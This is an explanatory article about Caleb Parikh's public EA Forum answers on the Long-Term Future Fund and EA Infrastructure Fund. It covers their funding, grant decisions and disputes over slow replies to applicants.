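# Caleb Parikh's public answers on the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund

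## The two funds, Parikh's role and the public threads

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation that came out of the movement, distributes donations through four separate funds. Two of these, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), supported much of the small-scale work on AI safety and on the movement's own institutions in the early 2020s. Caleb Parikh led EA Funds when the two funds faced the most public questioning. From 2023 he answered applicants, donors and critics on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He did so in Ask Me Anything threads (AMAs), where an organisation invites questions over a few days, and in comments under ordinary posts. His username on the Forum is calebp, and Linchuan Zhang, the colleague who most often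 answered alongside him, posts as Linch.

### The funds and their money

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs events, courses and the Forum, started EA Funds in 2017. CEA and EA Funds separated in 2020, according to *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023). The other two funds covered animal welfare and global health and play little part in what follows.

The LTFF aimed to improve the long-term course of civilisation. In practice it funded work to reduce global catastrophic risks, mainly from advanced AI and, to a lesser extent, pandemics. It also backed efforts to spread longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in what people do now. The EAIF's support was less direct and not tied to a particular cause. Barnes, Linch and calebp (2024) described its aim in *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)* as getting talent,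 capital and knowledge to projects that use the principles of effective altruism.

In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, Linch and calebp (2023) highlight grants that give an idea of the scale. The LTFF gave $200,000 to David Krueger for computing and stipends at a new AI alignment group in Cambridge, and $23,544 to Daniel Filan for twelve episodes of a podcast about AI risk. The EAIF paid $43,308 for a year of coordinating Spanish-speaking effective altruists, and $8,300 towards a short introductory book and brochure in Czech.

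The LTFF made about 250 grants worth about $10 million in 2022, or roughly $40,000 a grant, according to Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023) in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. Oliver Habryka, one of its fund managers, guessed in the same thread that the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff did this work. Other totals from the same weeks differ somewhat. A day before the AMA opened, Linch and calebp had put the LTFF's payments for 2022 at $12 million. Parikh counted more than 300 grants worth about $13 million, out of more than 1,000 applications, between January 2022 and April 2023. His total covers a longer period and refers to money recommended, which may differ from money paid out in the same months.

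The EAIF's totals are harder to reconcile. Barnes and colleagues reported 347 grants and $13.4 million for 2022 and the first half of 2023 together, yet the earlier fundraising post listed $13 million for 2022 alone. The two totals most likely count different things, since otherwise the EAIF gave away almost nothing in early 2023. These figures are best treated as accurate only to within a couple of million dollars. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin (2026) counts more than 820 LTFF grants totalling just under $35 million over the fund's whole life from 2017. So roughly 30% of that money went out in 2022, the year that most of Parikh's 2023 answers concern.

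Individual donors supplied part of the money, and much of the rest came from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in this field, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2022 it provided 40% of the LTFF's funding and 84% of the EAIF's. The LTFF received $7.4 million in donations that year and the EAIF received $10 million, in each case less than the fund paid out. Open Philanthropy had also been covering the whole operating budget of EA Funds, which Parikh put at about $700,000 a year. The EAIF relied on Open Philanthropy for most of its money and the LTFF did not, a difference that mattered when EA Funds and Open Philanthropy decided in 2023 to separate.

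### Who decided

Fund managers investigated the applications and voted on them. Each fund had around five managers at a time, some experienced and some assistants, and most had day jobs in the fields they were funding. EA Funds offered them $60 an hour, though many worked unpaid. A chair headed each fund and reviewed the managers' recommendations. At the start of August 2023, Asya Bergal chaired the LTFF and Max Daniel chaired the EAIF. Both also worked at Open Philanthropy. Daniel stepped down as chair on 2 August, and Bergal planned to step down in October.

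Legally, the fund managers only recommended grants. EA Funds was a project of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States, so a donation to the LTFF was legally a donation to one of those charities. Effective Ventures did the final checks on each grant and sent the payment. An applicant whom a fund manager had approved might still have paperwork to complete.

Parikh was project lead of EA Funds and oversaw all four of its funds. In August 2023 he was the organisation's only full-time employee, on a salary of about $100,000. When a questioner in the September AMA asked why a fund of this size relied on part-time staff, Lauro Langosco, a guest fund manager, replied that everyone apart from Parikh was part-time. Zhang corrected this, saying that he had recently begun spending about 95% of his working hours on EA Funds, but that Parikh had historically been the only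 full-time person. Earlier, Parikh had been a research assistant at the Global Priorities Institute, done community-building work as a contractor to CEA's community health team, and worked on global health policy.

Parikh's authority differed between the two funds. He became interim chair of the EAIF after Daniel's departure and still held that post in January 2024. When he answered questions about the EAIF in those months, he was reviewing its decisions and rethinking its strategy. Bergal had that role at the LTFF in September 2023. Parikh evaluated some of the LTFF's AI safety applications and ran the organisation around it, but he did not chair it. Lundin, writing in 2026, calls him "the former LTFF lead", so he took charge of that fund at some later point, and the title does not describe his role when he gave the 2023 answers.

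### The threads in order

On 2 August 2023 Parikh announced the separation from Open Philanthropy and a temporary scheme under which Open Philanthropy would match donations to both funds. On 29 August he and Zhang appealed for about $2.7 million for the LTFF and $1.7 million for the EAIF over the next six months. Parikh replied to readers' questions under both posts, discussing operating costs, whether the funds could offer applicants smaller sums, and how much more a donation was worth that week than later in the year.

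The LTFF opened its AMA the next day, 30 August, and loosely promised to focus on questions that arrived by 8 September. Donors and would-be applicants asked about a wide range of subjects, including the search for a new chair, waiting times, the odds of AI catastrophe and whether the fund used Salesforce. Parikh wrote nine of his ten answers on 5 September. In the tenth and longest, on 7 September, he defended the fund's response times. In November he followed up with a post describing invented applications similar to those the LTFF had narrowly turned down.

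The EAIF opened its AMA on 12 January 2024, when the matching offer had three weeks left, and the hosts said they hoped for donations. Parikh's four answers, posted on the 23rd and 26th, cover shared housing for junior researchers, lessons from disappointing grants, and which ways of spreading effective altruist ideas seemed to work. Later that year, another thread collected applicants' complaints about slow and missed replies.

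Parikh's public statements are sparser after that. In February 2025 he posted a reminder to apply to an LTFF grant round, and in April a short piece urging readers to consider founding a for-profit company instead. A merger with CEA was announced at the end of April. He kept commenting on the Forum into late 2025, at least once about a programme unrelated to the funds. His last long statement about the LTFF is the post announcing its closure, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), where he warns that he is speaking for himself and that other fund managers may disagree with parts of it.

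### Reading the answers

Parikh wrote ten comments in the best-known of these threads, the September 2023 AMA, while Zhang wrote about thirty. Daniel Eth, a guest fund manager, wrote about as many as Parikh, and Habryka, Bergal, Langosco and Lawrence Chan each added a handful or fewer. This was partly a division of labour. Zhang described himself that December as the main person in charge of public communications for EA Funds. Of the twenty posts that calebp's Forum profile lists up to April 2025, Zhang is the first-named author of ten and Parikh of seven. In the EAIF thread, Tom Barnes, a guest fund manager there, gave six answers and Parikh gave four. Zhang is also named on that post but gave no answers. When someone writes that "EA Funds said" something in an AMA, the source is more likely than not a comment by someone other than Parikh.

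The grantmakers did not clear their answers with one another, so one grantmaker's answer can't be taken as the fund's view. In the September thread a critic, Ryan Carey, told the fund that it could not "get it together on a basic level". Zhang replied that this was very fair, and 58 minutes later Parikh replied that it was not. On another question, Zhang doubted that the LTFF ever received competitive applications to help non-human minds in the far future, but Parikh said he thought it had already funded some work on digital sentience.

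They also wrote quickly and said so. Parikh uses "My impression is" and "I'd guess" throughout his comments. Under the August fundraising post, he estimated how fast the value of a donation would fall, then called the estimates "mostly my gut impression" and asked other fund managers to weigh in. He states on his profile that his opinions are his own unless he says otherwise. His guesses still deserve more weight than most people's because he was the one person who worked on the funds full-time, and some of his figures, such as the count of applications and grants, came from EA Funds' own reporting. But the guesses and the counts often appear in the same paragraph, and people who quote the guesses tend to leave out the words that mark them as guesses.

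Some copies of the threads leave out the commenters' names, which probably causes the most confusion with *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020), an AMA the same fund held in December 2020 on many of the same subjects. The fund's team then was Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Habryka, Adam Gleave and Bergal, and Jonas Vollmer headed EA Funds. Parikh was not on that team. Without names, a 2020 remark about independent researchers or renewed grants looks just like one from 2023, and Habryka and Bergal answered in both years. Nuño Sempere's mirror of the Forum prints the name and time beside each comment, which settles most doubts.

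### The merger and Parikh's present role

*EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) announced on 30 April 2025 that EA Funds would rejoin CEA, where it had started. Zachary Robinson was CEA's chief executive and Oscar Howie its chief of staff. Effective Ventures was winding down, so both projects needed a new legal home, and they chose to share one. The case for merging was mostly operational. EA Funds made grants across borders under awkward rules and turned over more than $10 million a year with two full-time employees. CEA was already building the finance and legal teams that such work requires.

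Under the new arrangement fund managers would go on recommending grants and CEA would take over the checks that Effective Ventures had done. Money given to one fund would stay with that fund. The three authors admitted a cost: projects that compete with CEA might find it harder to get funding, and grantmakers inside CEA might favour its interests in ways that nobody could fully correct. The move also held up applicants, since no new grant recommendations would go through in June and July 2025. The merger took effect in the middle of that year. (Older documents can mislead on this point, because until 2022 Effective Ventures was itself called CEA.)

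Parikh no longer leads EA Funds, although a 2025 version of his profile says he does. Loïc Watine became its director in January 2026. Three months later, Watine (2026) concluded in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* that every fund needed a full-time head, and that without one, important things slipped, including replies to applicants. He was then recruiting for both the LTFF and the EAIF. Parikh has kept to the older view, arguing in the closing post that full-time grantmakers seldom build deep knowledge of a field because they spend so little time running organisations or doing technical work. He says the LTFF had relied on part-timers for that reason.

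The LTFF closed in August 2026, and a new Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff under Lowe Lundin took over most of the areas it had funded. Parikh is an adviser to that fund. He also planned to take part in the first round of Lightcone Commons, a funding platform started by Habryka that was to distribute much of the LTFF's remaining money.

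## How applications were judged and which people and projects were funded

In the September 2023 AMA, Parikh estimated that 50 to 60% of LTFF applicants had heard of the fund through the EA community, meaning the Forum, local groups, events and personal contacts. Another 10 to 15% came through programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs new AI alignment researchers with mentors. No other route accounted for more than 10%. He called the figures approximate and based them on a brief look at about 200 application forms. His phrase "top 200 or so applications" could mean either the best applications or the first ones on his list.

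### From application to decision

In a reply in the 2024 thread of complaints, EA Funds listed the stages that followed. EA Funds assigned the application to one fund manager, who read it, often asked the applicant questions, and checked references. Other managers then voted. After the chair and then outside advisers reviewed the evaluation, the chair gave the applicant a decision, which still depended on legal review. Hardly any applications dropped out early. More than 100 were in the LTFF's pipeline at the time, and fewer than 10% of the previous month's applications were obvious rejections.

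The process in September 2023 seems to have been less thorough than this. Zhang said that two or three people rated each application. Eth added that more people did so when an application was close to the bar or when a wrong decision would have worse consequences. Habryka wrote that one manager evaluated the vast majority of grants and the chair then "sanity-checked" them. The two accounts are compatible if Zhang was counting the chair as a rater, but in that case most applications never went to a vote of the other managers. Habryka blamed the volume of requests, which he said had left the managers little time to discuss grants. Bergal, whom Zhang quoted, said the fund had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

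An applicant's chances depended a good deal on which manager picked up the application, because the managers disagreed about what was worth funding. Parikh recalled differing substantively with a colleague on several AI safety applications, over which research was likely to be productive, who should decide that, and what incentives a grant would create for everyone else. Habryka expected the most disagreement over grants that might cause bad publicity and projects to improve people's reasoning. Zhang mentioned pay as another point of disagreement. The fund usually offered about 70% of what a person could earn elsewhere, which for a graduate student in a technical field was far more than a normal academic stipend.

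Applicants used an online form, and the managers evaluated applications in Airtable and Google Docs. Parikh said the fund had no internal tool for cost-effectiveness estimates and that managers used whatever they liked. He had been trying Squiggle, a programming language for calculations with uncertain quantities, and found it useful but slow. Zhang criticised the lack of estimates more harshly than any of the fund's critics in the thread did. He wrote that good consequentialists would have detailed estimates of the value of their grants and would check them afterwards, "but we aren't very competent".

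The EAIF was no more systematic. In its January 2024 AMA, Barnes said the fund had no process for evaluating past grants, apart from a short form that grantees filled in after six months. He said his own habit was to read a project's description without looking at the budget, write down what he would be willing to pay for that kind of work, and only then look at the sum requested. This is an easy way to guard against anchoring on the applicant's number, though it still relies on one person's sense of what things are worth.

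Barnes also gave the most complete advice to applicants. The EAIF suggested spending one or two hours on the form and writing 2,000 to 5,000 characters. The most common mistakes he saw were a vague account of how the project would do good, a lack of referees, and irrelevant achievements used to hide a weak track record. He thought individual decisions were extremely noisy and worried that people who narrowly missed the bar would read too much into a rejection.

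### The funding bar and the near misses

The funding bar, the expected value an application has to reach, moved with the money available. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, a post from August 2023, reports that the LTFF received 878 applications from March 2022 to March 2023 and funded 263 (30%), at an average of $34,600. By August 2023 the bar had risen. Lawrence Chan had just reviewed a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund a third to a half of them, a much larger share than the fund could afford, as Linch and calebp noted in their appeal that month.

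Parikh's November 2023 post describes ten narrowly rejected applications, each a fictional version of one to three real ones from the previous three months. They total $467,000, and all ten applicants are individuals.

One applicant, a software engineer with seven years at prominent technology companies, wants $50,000 for six months to move into AI safety. He would run interpretability experiments on a Go-playing program, take technical courses and prepare for job interviews. Parikh noted in the engineer's favour that he had changed careers successfully before, had helped run a local effective altruism group, and was asking for only half his old salary. Another applicant wants $50,000 for nine months to study what language models know and to build lie detectors for them. This applicant has two workshop papers and an earlier, smaller LTFF grant, which Parikh rated as fairly successful but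 outside the top 5% of the previous year's results. A third, a former academic with several papers in well-regarded journals, wants $25,000 to spend four months studying how Australia would cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere.

Parikh gave no separate reason for each rejection. He wrote that these were the most promising applications the fund had turned down for lack of money, and suggested that donors give more to the LTFF if they liked the list better than their next-best option, and less if they didn't. A reader who asked whether grants just above the bar looked any better was told that they looked much the same, with no sharp fall in quality at the bar. That is useful for a rejected applicant to know, and it also means that small differences between managers would have decided many cases. A year later, *The Grant Decision Boundary* updated the exercise with grants the fund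 had narrowly accepted or rejected. Its list opens with the same sort of request, a six-month stipend for independent AI safety research.

Readers proposed several ways to fund more projects with the same money. One pointed out that an applicant who accepted 80% of the sum requested would be 25% more cost-effective, which might be enough to qualify for a grant. The reply under Parikh's post was that the LTFF made such counter-offers fairly regularly, but that applicants often had other options that made a 20% cut unattractive. During the August appeal Tyler Maule, a donor, had suggested paying half of each grant at once and the rest when larger donors arrived. Eth thought that delayed payment would bring "a whole host of problems". Another grantmaker gave examples, saying that people with three months' funding would spend much of that time looking for jobs, and that it may not even be possible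 to fund a graduate student for part of a semester. Maule was unpersuaded, because if money was as scarce as Parikh suggested, he would rather fund fourteen researchers with these difficulties than ten without them.

Another reader, Mckiev, asked the LTFF to publish its waiting list, with scores, so that donors could fund the projects directly. Parikh asked in reply whether donors needed to know who the applicants were, and gave an invented example of a request to fund AI safety events in New York. Mckiev wanted real projects, because an LTFF endorsement would be a strong signal to other funders. The November post still used invented examples.

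Parikh was also wary of naming the grants he thought were mistakes. When Neel Nanda asked which past grants the managers disagreed with, he warned that criticising particular applications could look like "punching down" and would make applying riskier than applicants had expected. His concern was fair, since many applicants were students or had just left a job. But it meant that outsiders could examine the LTFF's judgement only through fictional cases or grants it had already approved.

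### Individuals or established organisations

The LTFF chose to specialise in early-stage projects. Linch and calebp argued in their appeal that small grants let people test their fit for a kind of work and prepare to approach funders who make larger grants. Anyone could apply at any time, so the fund could find people outside its managers' circles. It also gave small projects a source of money other than Open Philanthropy, which made it safer for them to disagree with Open Philanthropy. One of their examples is SERI MATS, which received $316,000 from the LTFF for an eight-week programme and grew into an established one that has sent a number of people into full-time alignment research.

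In the September AMA, Eth wrote that for many of the weaker applicants who still got funded, the main benefit came from the chance that they would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research, and the work they did during the grant mattered less. On this view, a grant is like a cheap trial, and the policy can be sound even if most trials fail.

The main objection is that such grants may waste talented people. Zhang and Parikh conceded in the appeal that donors who pay for many small projects subsidise a community of grant-seekers, some of whom might do more good in a technology firm, a policy job or a university. They called the problem structural and did not expect to solve it. They also admitted that EA Funds gave its grantees much less guidance than the head of a medium-sized organisation gives to staff.

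Parikh's remarks became less favourable to independent work within a few months. A footnote to the November post says he was seriously considering a four-month investigation of whether the fund should back larger, established projects instead, which he thought would also take much less effort to evaluate per dollar. Asked in the EAIF thread two months later which grants he regretted, he said he sometimes felt the fund was backing too many weak projects, but then a marginal one would do surprisingly well. His general lessons were mostly cautionary. He said that people did worse than they expected in areas where they had little experience, and that ambitious but unreliable grantees had hidden downsides. He also thought it was sometimes right to steer a person towards a job at an established organisation even when their application was above the bar, because grants had drawbacks that the applicant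 might not see. He described this as a bit more paternalistic than he used to think was acceptable.

In 2025 Parikh, commenting as calebp, offered some evidence on the other side in a discussion of "bycatch", people whom the movement draws in but who never find useful work there. He looked up about 18 recipients of early-career LTFF grants and found at least 14 doing work he considered clearly relevant to AI safety, effective altruism or catastrophic risks. He could not quickly tell what the other four were doing.

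That is a high rate, but the check is weak evidence. Parikh spent at most about 20 minutes on it, judged relevance himself, and did not explain how he had picked the 18. Even if they were a random sample, 14 out of 18 would be consistent with a true rate from about half to over nine in ten. A commenter raised the more serious problem that LTFF grantees are the most persistent and accomplished applicants, so they were always the least likely to end up as bycatch. The natural comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed the bar, since the fund thought them about as good, but Parikh did not look at them. He called the result a moderate update for himself and said it shouldn't be much of one for others.

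In *Consider starting a for-profit company instead*, calebp (2025) encouraged some founders who wanted to build a large organisation quickly to leave the grant system altogether. He thought it extremely difficult to run a nonprofit on more than $30 million a year, an ordinary budget for a company. He also argued that founders who raise money from investors take less away from other good projects, because that money would otherwise do little good, whereas altruistic donors already spend theirs reasonably well. Nonprofits also lack a "kill function", he said, because few people complain about a bad free service, whereas customers stop paying for a bad product.

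Some readers disagreed with Parikh. Nick Laing guessed that companies fail five or ten times as often as nonprofits, but Parikh doubted that this held for equally ambitious projects. A commenter called huw had modelled the choice between a start-up and a charity before taking a job at a mental health charity. In his model, the average start-up founder would eventually donate about $56 million, while the average new charity from a well-known incubator would raise about $6 million. He still chose the charity, partly because he expected investors to eliminate a company's social benefit as it grew. Parikh replied that the model overstated the case for the charity because it compared money donated with money spent. When Tyler John objected that most effective altruists are poorly suited to running companies, Parikh mostly agreed and said he had only meant to list some underrated advantages.

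Little of the post applies to a researcher on a six-month stipend, who was never going to raise venture capital. Its point about feedback does apply, because independent researchers also have no customers and the funds rarely checked how their work turned out. Parikh told huw that he still spent most of his time trying to fund nonprofits. Grants to individuals were also legally harder to make, which is one of the reasons he gives for ending the fund in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

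### Parikh's views on fields of work

Parikh was more sceptical than his colleagues about efforts to slow AI down. In the September AMA, Greg Colbourn urged the LTFF to fund campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, arguing that alignment research would not be finished in time. Chan was sympathetic and said he would be interested in funding work that gave researchers more time. Parikh replied that he was "pretty unsure of the sign" of such work, meaning he was unsure whether it would help or harm.

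Parikh worried about compute overhangs. If developers stop training larger models while chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, unused computing power builds up, and AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends, leaving less time to react. He thought plans that avoided an overhang were nearly impossible to carry out. Colbourn answered that a moratorium, backed by a taboo like the one against human cloning, could last until there was global agreement that stronger models were safe. Parikh did not reply. He described his view as probably uncommon at the LTFF and said he had discussed it in depth with only one other member, Thomas Larsen. He still presented AI policy work as promising, and his ten near misses include a $40,000 request from someone hoping to help bring about American legislation on frontier AI.

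In a later comment, calebp said he thought that work on protecting democracy, on AI-driven persuasion, and on AI-assisted coups was probably more useful at the margin than additional research on alignment and control.

Parikh's view on funding biosecurity depended mostly on how much money was available. Eth thought that the LTFF had funded too much biosecurity work at the expense of AI. Parikh replied that most of those grants dated from before the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to the movement. He said that funding such work was more reasonable then because money was plentiful, and that the fund should still support "stellar" projects now that it had less. Eth accepted the point about timing but noted that he also tended to score biosecurity applications lower than his colleagues did, so money does not explain the whole difference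 in views. The LTFF had no technical expert in biosecurity at the time and relied on outside advice. Parikh later said that the movement had done a bad job of bringing people into biosecurity and had only recently begun to improve, though he added that he was no expert.

He was more enthusiastic about digital sentience, the question of whether computer systems could have experiences that matter morally. He said he would be excited to see more applications in this area, and that they could compete with AI safety grants if the funding bar fell, as he expected.

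The LTFF rarely funded work unrelated to AI. When a commenter, FJehn, asked about other catastrophic risks, Parikh confirmed that grants outside AI and biosecurity were rare, that biosecurity grants had themselves become relatively rare, and that the exceptions were mostly in forecasting, field-building and broad strategy research. FJehn wanted the fund's website to say so, so that people working on climate change, volcanoes or asteroids wouldn't waste their time applying. Parikh was reluctant to rule those areas out while the fund still made a few such grants, but he promised to check whether the mix of applications differed much from the mix of grants. The successor fund is more explicit about its scope. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where they overlap with AI, and expects digital sentience to be a small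 minority of its grants.

### What the EAIF looked for

The EAIF found it harder to define its purpose. In *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA*, Linch, calebp and Barnes (2023) admitted that its focus had been "somewhat scattershot", which made it hard for managers to know what to aim for and for donors to judge the results. Zhang (2024), in *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, describes the new plan as favouring research into which causes matter most and community-building not tied to any one cause.

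Parikh gave his most concrete criteria in reply to CEEALAR, an organisation that offers free or subsidised housing and workspace to people working on catastrophic risks. It had failed to win EAIF grants and asked whether the fund saw a role for such places. Without judging CEEALAR itself, Parikh said housing many junior people together for long periods while they worked on hard questions could damage their mental health, attract bad press or trap them in a poor learning environment. He preferred projects in an existing hub, for people who had good options elsewhere and so would not feel trapped. He also wanted serious intellectual standards, professional handling of incidents, and a record of residents moving on to high-impact jobs. A former CEEALAR grantee, Siao Si, objected that people in a hub least need another place to meet. Parikh agreed that they run into each other anyway, but thought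 offices in hubs still produced many connections that would not otherwise happen.

Parikh judged outreach projects largely by who was running them. He thought many effective altruists were well suited to running university groups and specialised workshops, offering career advice, or writing good blog posts. YouTube channels and newspaper articles had worked in some cases, but he thought they were a bad fit for most people.

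He also said that applicants from within the community, or with recognised credentials, took far less time to evaluate, but that relying on them too heavily would probably harm the community in the long run. He said only that the balance was hard. At least half of the LTFF's applicants came from the community and both funds were short of staff time, which created pressure to favour familiar applicants.

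It was unclear whether enough projects suited the EAIF's new focus. Angelina Li looked through a year of its grants and found almost nothing that seemed likely to help the movement notice new priorities. Barnes agreed that such projects were hard to find and thought the fund might have to solicit them. *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* (hbesceli, 2024) reported that by late November 2024 the fund had made $1.1 million of grants that year and had $3.3 million in hand, so more money would not have changed its immediate decisions.

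## How long applicants waited and how the waits were counted

In August 2023 Bergal reported that the LTFF's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. She put the mean over the fund's whole history at 54 days but called it very unstable. EA Funds was still telling applicants on its website that the LTFF would decide within eight weeks, and typically in four.

A median of 29 days means that half of the applicants heard within 29 days. The mean is higher because a few very long waits raise it a great deal but barely affect the median. The two figures together also show that the fund broke its promise, because if every applicant had heard within eight weeks (56 days) and half had heard within 29 days, the mean would have been at most about 43 days. This comparison is slightly rough because Bergal's two figures cover different periods, but the actual mean was well above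 43 days.

For someone about to apply, the median is the better guide to a typical wait. It is of little use in estimating how much longer someone who has already waited 40 days will wait. Esben Kran, a reader, asked for the full distribution and for separate figures for successful applications, since quick rejections might make the fund look faster than it was for everyone else. He got no answer in the AMA.

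### The dispute in the September AMA

Nuño Sempere asked in the AMA hosted by Linch Zhang and colleagues how long the delays were and what the fund was doing about them. Zhang put the median at about a month and the mean at about two months, which he called "obviously very bad". He thought the shortage of money was making the delays worse. The fund was holding applications it would have approved under its old bar while it waited for donations or tried to refer the applications to other funders, and he was putting fundraising ahead of replies. Eth added that a higher bar raised the stakes of borderline decisions, so managers deliberated longer.

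Ryan Carey called the malfunctioning severe. He said that a two-month average presumably included many easy decisions, and that the fund warned applicants it might miss their deadlines but not that it might miss its own. He had also heard that people had to send several emails, weeks after a deadline had passed, to find out what was happening. He thought it made sense to give the LTFF some money for now, but said that if it lacked basic competence, people who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere.

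Zhang thought this was fair, promised to correct the website, and told donors that Manifund, a newer funding platform, was probably faster. Parikh thought it was unfair. He agreed that the LTFF was slower than he would like and than its website indicated, but he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview. He didn't see how Carey could know that the LTFF was slower than average. He cited the 29-day median and the fund's totals of more than 1,000 applications and about $13 million in grants over the same sixteen months. He said the fund had done this mostly with part-timers, while dealing with the FTX collapse and accepting applications at any time.

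Carey replied that the volume was impressive, but people would still judge a grantmaker harshly if it struggled to provide its basic service. The LTFF was missing a standard it had set for itself. He thought the standard was reasonable because the LTFF in earlier years and Fast Grants, a programme known for quick decisions, had both been fast.

By this point Parikh was comparing the fund with its peers, while Carey was comparing it with its own promises. Zhang later explained that he had sided with Carey because, as a fund manager, he often felt disorganized, whereas Parikh could see that other funders weren't clearly doing better. Zhang and Parikh discussed what "basic level" ought to mean without settling it, but they agreed that the fund should give applicants more accurate expectations. Parikh doubted that doing so would have increased the fund's impact by more than 10%.

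Carey was right about the promise, and Parikh didn't dispute it. Parikh's reply is more relevant to Carey's conclusion, since moving money to another funder helps applicants only if that funder is faster. But Parikh relied only on complaints and had no response times for the other funders. Habryka had also written two days earlier that Open Philanthropy had trouble replying to its grantees on time, and that the LTFF had "even longer response times".

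The best support for Parikh came from Abraham Rowe, who had done a lot of traditional nonprofit fundraising. From that experience, he guessed that a two-month response was faster than 80% of foundations and other institutional funders, and a one-month response faster than 95%, with three to six months as the norm. He also thought EA Funds was the fastest on average among the effective altruist funders he knew. But he wasn't sure that traditional foundations were the right comparison. His figures also don't address Carey's complaint, because a foundation that tells applicants to expect an answer in six months and replies after five has met its stated timeline. In a later reply about *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, someone at EA Funds also called the funds broadly faster than comparable ones, but admitted that evaluation was still slower than they would like.

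Habryka defended the LTFF on different grounds, saying that the number of grants had grown about fivefold in one to two years and that the fund would otherwise have been doing very well on the basics. Carey accepted that a temporary fivefold increase could cause serious problems. Between 2020 and the year to March 2023, according to Bergal's figures, applications roughly quadrupled from 211 and grants rose almost eightfold from 34. These figures are broadly consistent with Habryka's claim about the size of the increase, but show no sign that it was temporary. Another commenter, Rebecca, objected that a fund ought to have adapted its systems after eight months or more, for instance by automating deadline reminders. Zhang replied that the LTFF already had automatic reminders, but that once managers ignored one deadline, it became easier to ignore the next.

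### Two applicants' experiences

JJ Hepburn's organisation, AI Safety Support, ran out of money while waiting for the LTFF to decide on its application. A few days after announcing that it was closing, Hepburn learned that the fund had delayed its decision because it was short of money, and that it would already have rejected the application if it had been below the fund's normal bar. He would have liked to know this sooner, because a private donor who could have paid for a year of the work had hesitated, assuming that the LTFF's silence meant it had concerns. A faster decision might only have postponed the closure, since Hepburn was also burnt out by then and said that even a full grant would not have kept him running the project after the grant ended.

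Hepburn cared more about certainty than speed. He would rather expect an answer in 90 days and get it in 85 than expect it in 30 and get it in 35. He thought published averages made waiting worse, because an applicant five days past the average can't tell whether to send a reminder. He compared them to a taxi app that showed the average wait worldwide instead of the driver's position on a map. He wanted grantmakers to set due dates that were "embarrassingly achievable".

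The second case concerned the EAIF. On 20 October 2023 Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist, applied for money to treat effective altruists for free. He gave 24 November as his deadline and, according to an automatic reply, could expect a decision before then. At the end of January Parikh told him that the fund was interested in a grant on different terms, subject to legal review. Ivanov took this as a yes and stopped accepting new clients. In March 2024, nearly five months after applying, he complained on the Forum that he still had no final answer, although he had sent 35 emails to three fund managers.

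Parikh apologised. He said the communication had been worse than he would have liked, many of the errors were his own, and he should have been more realistic about how long such a grant would take. But he did not think he had, in general, promised to reply by particular dates. He had said the fund aimed to reply by those dates, and he accepted blame for not making the difference clear. He also disputed that the fund had approved the application. He said it had rejected the original request, because it could not show a clear enough public benefit, and was exploring whether a different version would be legal. He later added that a plain rejection would have been better, even if it had lowered Ivanov's chance of getting money.

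Ivanov replied by quoting two of Parikh's messages. In one, Parikh assured him of an update within a few days, and in the other he said the fund expected to decide that week. A commenter said the first was a commitment and the second a prediction, which seems right and would make each man partly correct. Another commenter thought that even if all the dates had been predictions, Parikh had missed enough of them that he should have trusted his forecasts less. That criticism is more serious, because repeatedly missed estimates mislead applicants even when they aren't promises.

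Others agreed with Parikh that nobody should act on an expression of interest as if it were a contract. Several people described waits of three or four months and unanswered emails at one fund or the other. One of them, who had received a grant after a long delay, thought the cause was probably overworked people in a difficult legal position. Their main complaint was that the form had implied a much quicker answer. Parikh said that in some of the cases described, the applicants had taken weeks to answer short questions, or had received money elsewhere without telling the fund.

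Barnes, the manager responsible for Ivanov's application, apologised for his own part. He had not reached an initial decision until 20 November, four days before the deadline. The EAIF had gone from five part-time managers in the summer of 2023 to three, and then to Barnes and Parikh. Barnes doubted that the fund had used more than a quarter of one full-time worker's hours over the previous three months.

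### What the 2024 figures left out

EA Funds answered the complaints with new figures, covering all of its funds:

| Applications received in the last | Mean wait | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 days | 15 days |
| 60 days | 23 days | 20 days |
| 90 days | 25 days | 20 days |

These figures look much better than the 2023 ones, but recent applications haven't been open long enough to show a long wait. If ten people apply to a fund on the same day, and eight hear back after 20 days and two after 150, the true mean wait is 46 days. An average calculated on day 30 would be 20 days if it left out the two open cases, or 22 if it treated them as closed that day. The second method would give 34 days on day 90. On day 30, the fund would therefore appear to answer in about three weeks, even though a fifth of its applicants will wait five months. Ivanov's own application was too old to be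 in any of the three rows.

EA Funds warned that the 30-day figures were volatile because they included open applications. When commenters asked how it had counted those, it replied that looking only at closed applications, or only at open ones, changed the results by up to ten days, a large difference when the averages were between 14 and 25 days. As a better method, one critic proposed counting only applications at least three months old, stating what share of them had received no answer, and giving the 20th, 50th, 80th and 95th percentiles. EA Funds said the approach seemed reasonable.

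Another commenter asked about people who withdrew because they were tired of waiting. EA Funds had counted the date of withdrawal as the date of a decision, so an applicant who gave up after 60 days was recorded as having been answered in 60 days. The commenter thought this made the average look better than it was. EA Funds replied that withdrawals were very rare, that at most 5% of them were due to slowness, and that leaving them out would change the averages by less than a day. It was probably right about the averages, though it did not record reasons for withdrawal and was estimating. But the count of formal withdrawals leaves out most of the people the commenter was concerned about. Hepburn said he had given up on his project before he realised it, and he knew of grantees who never applied again because of how the process had gone.

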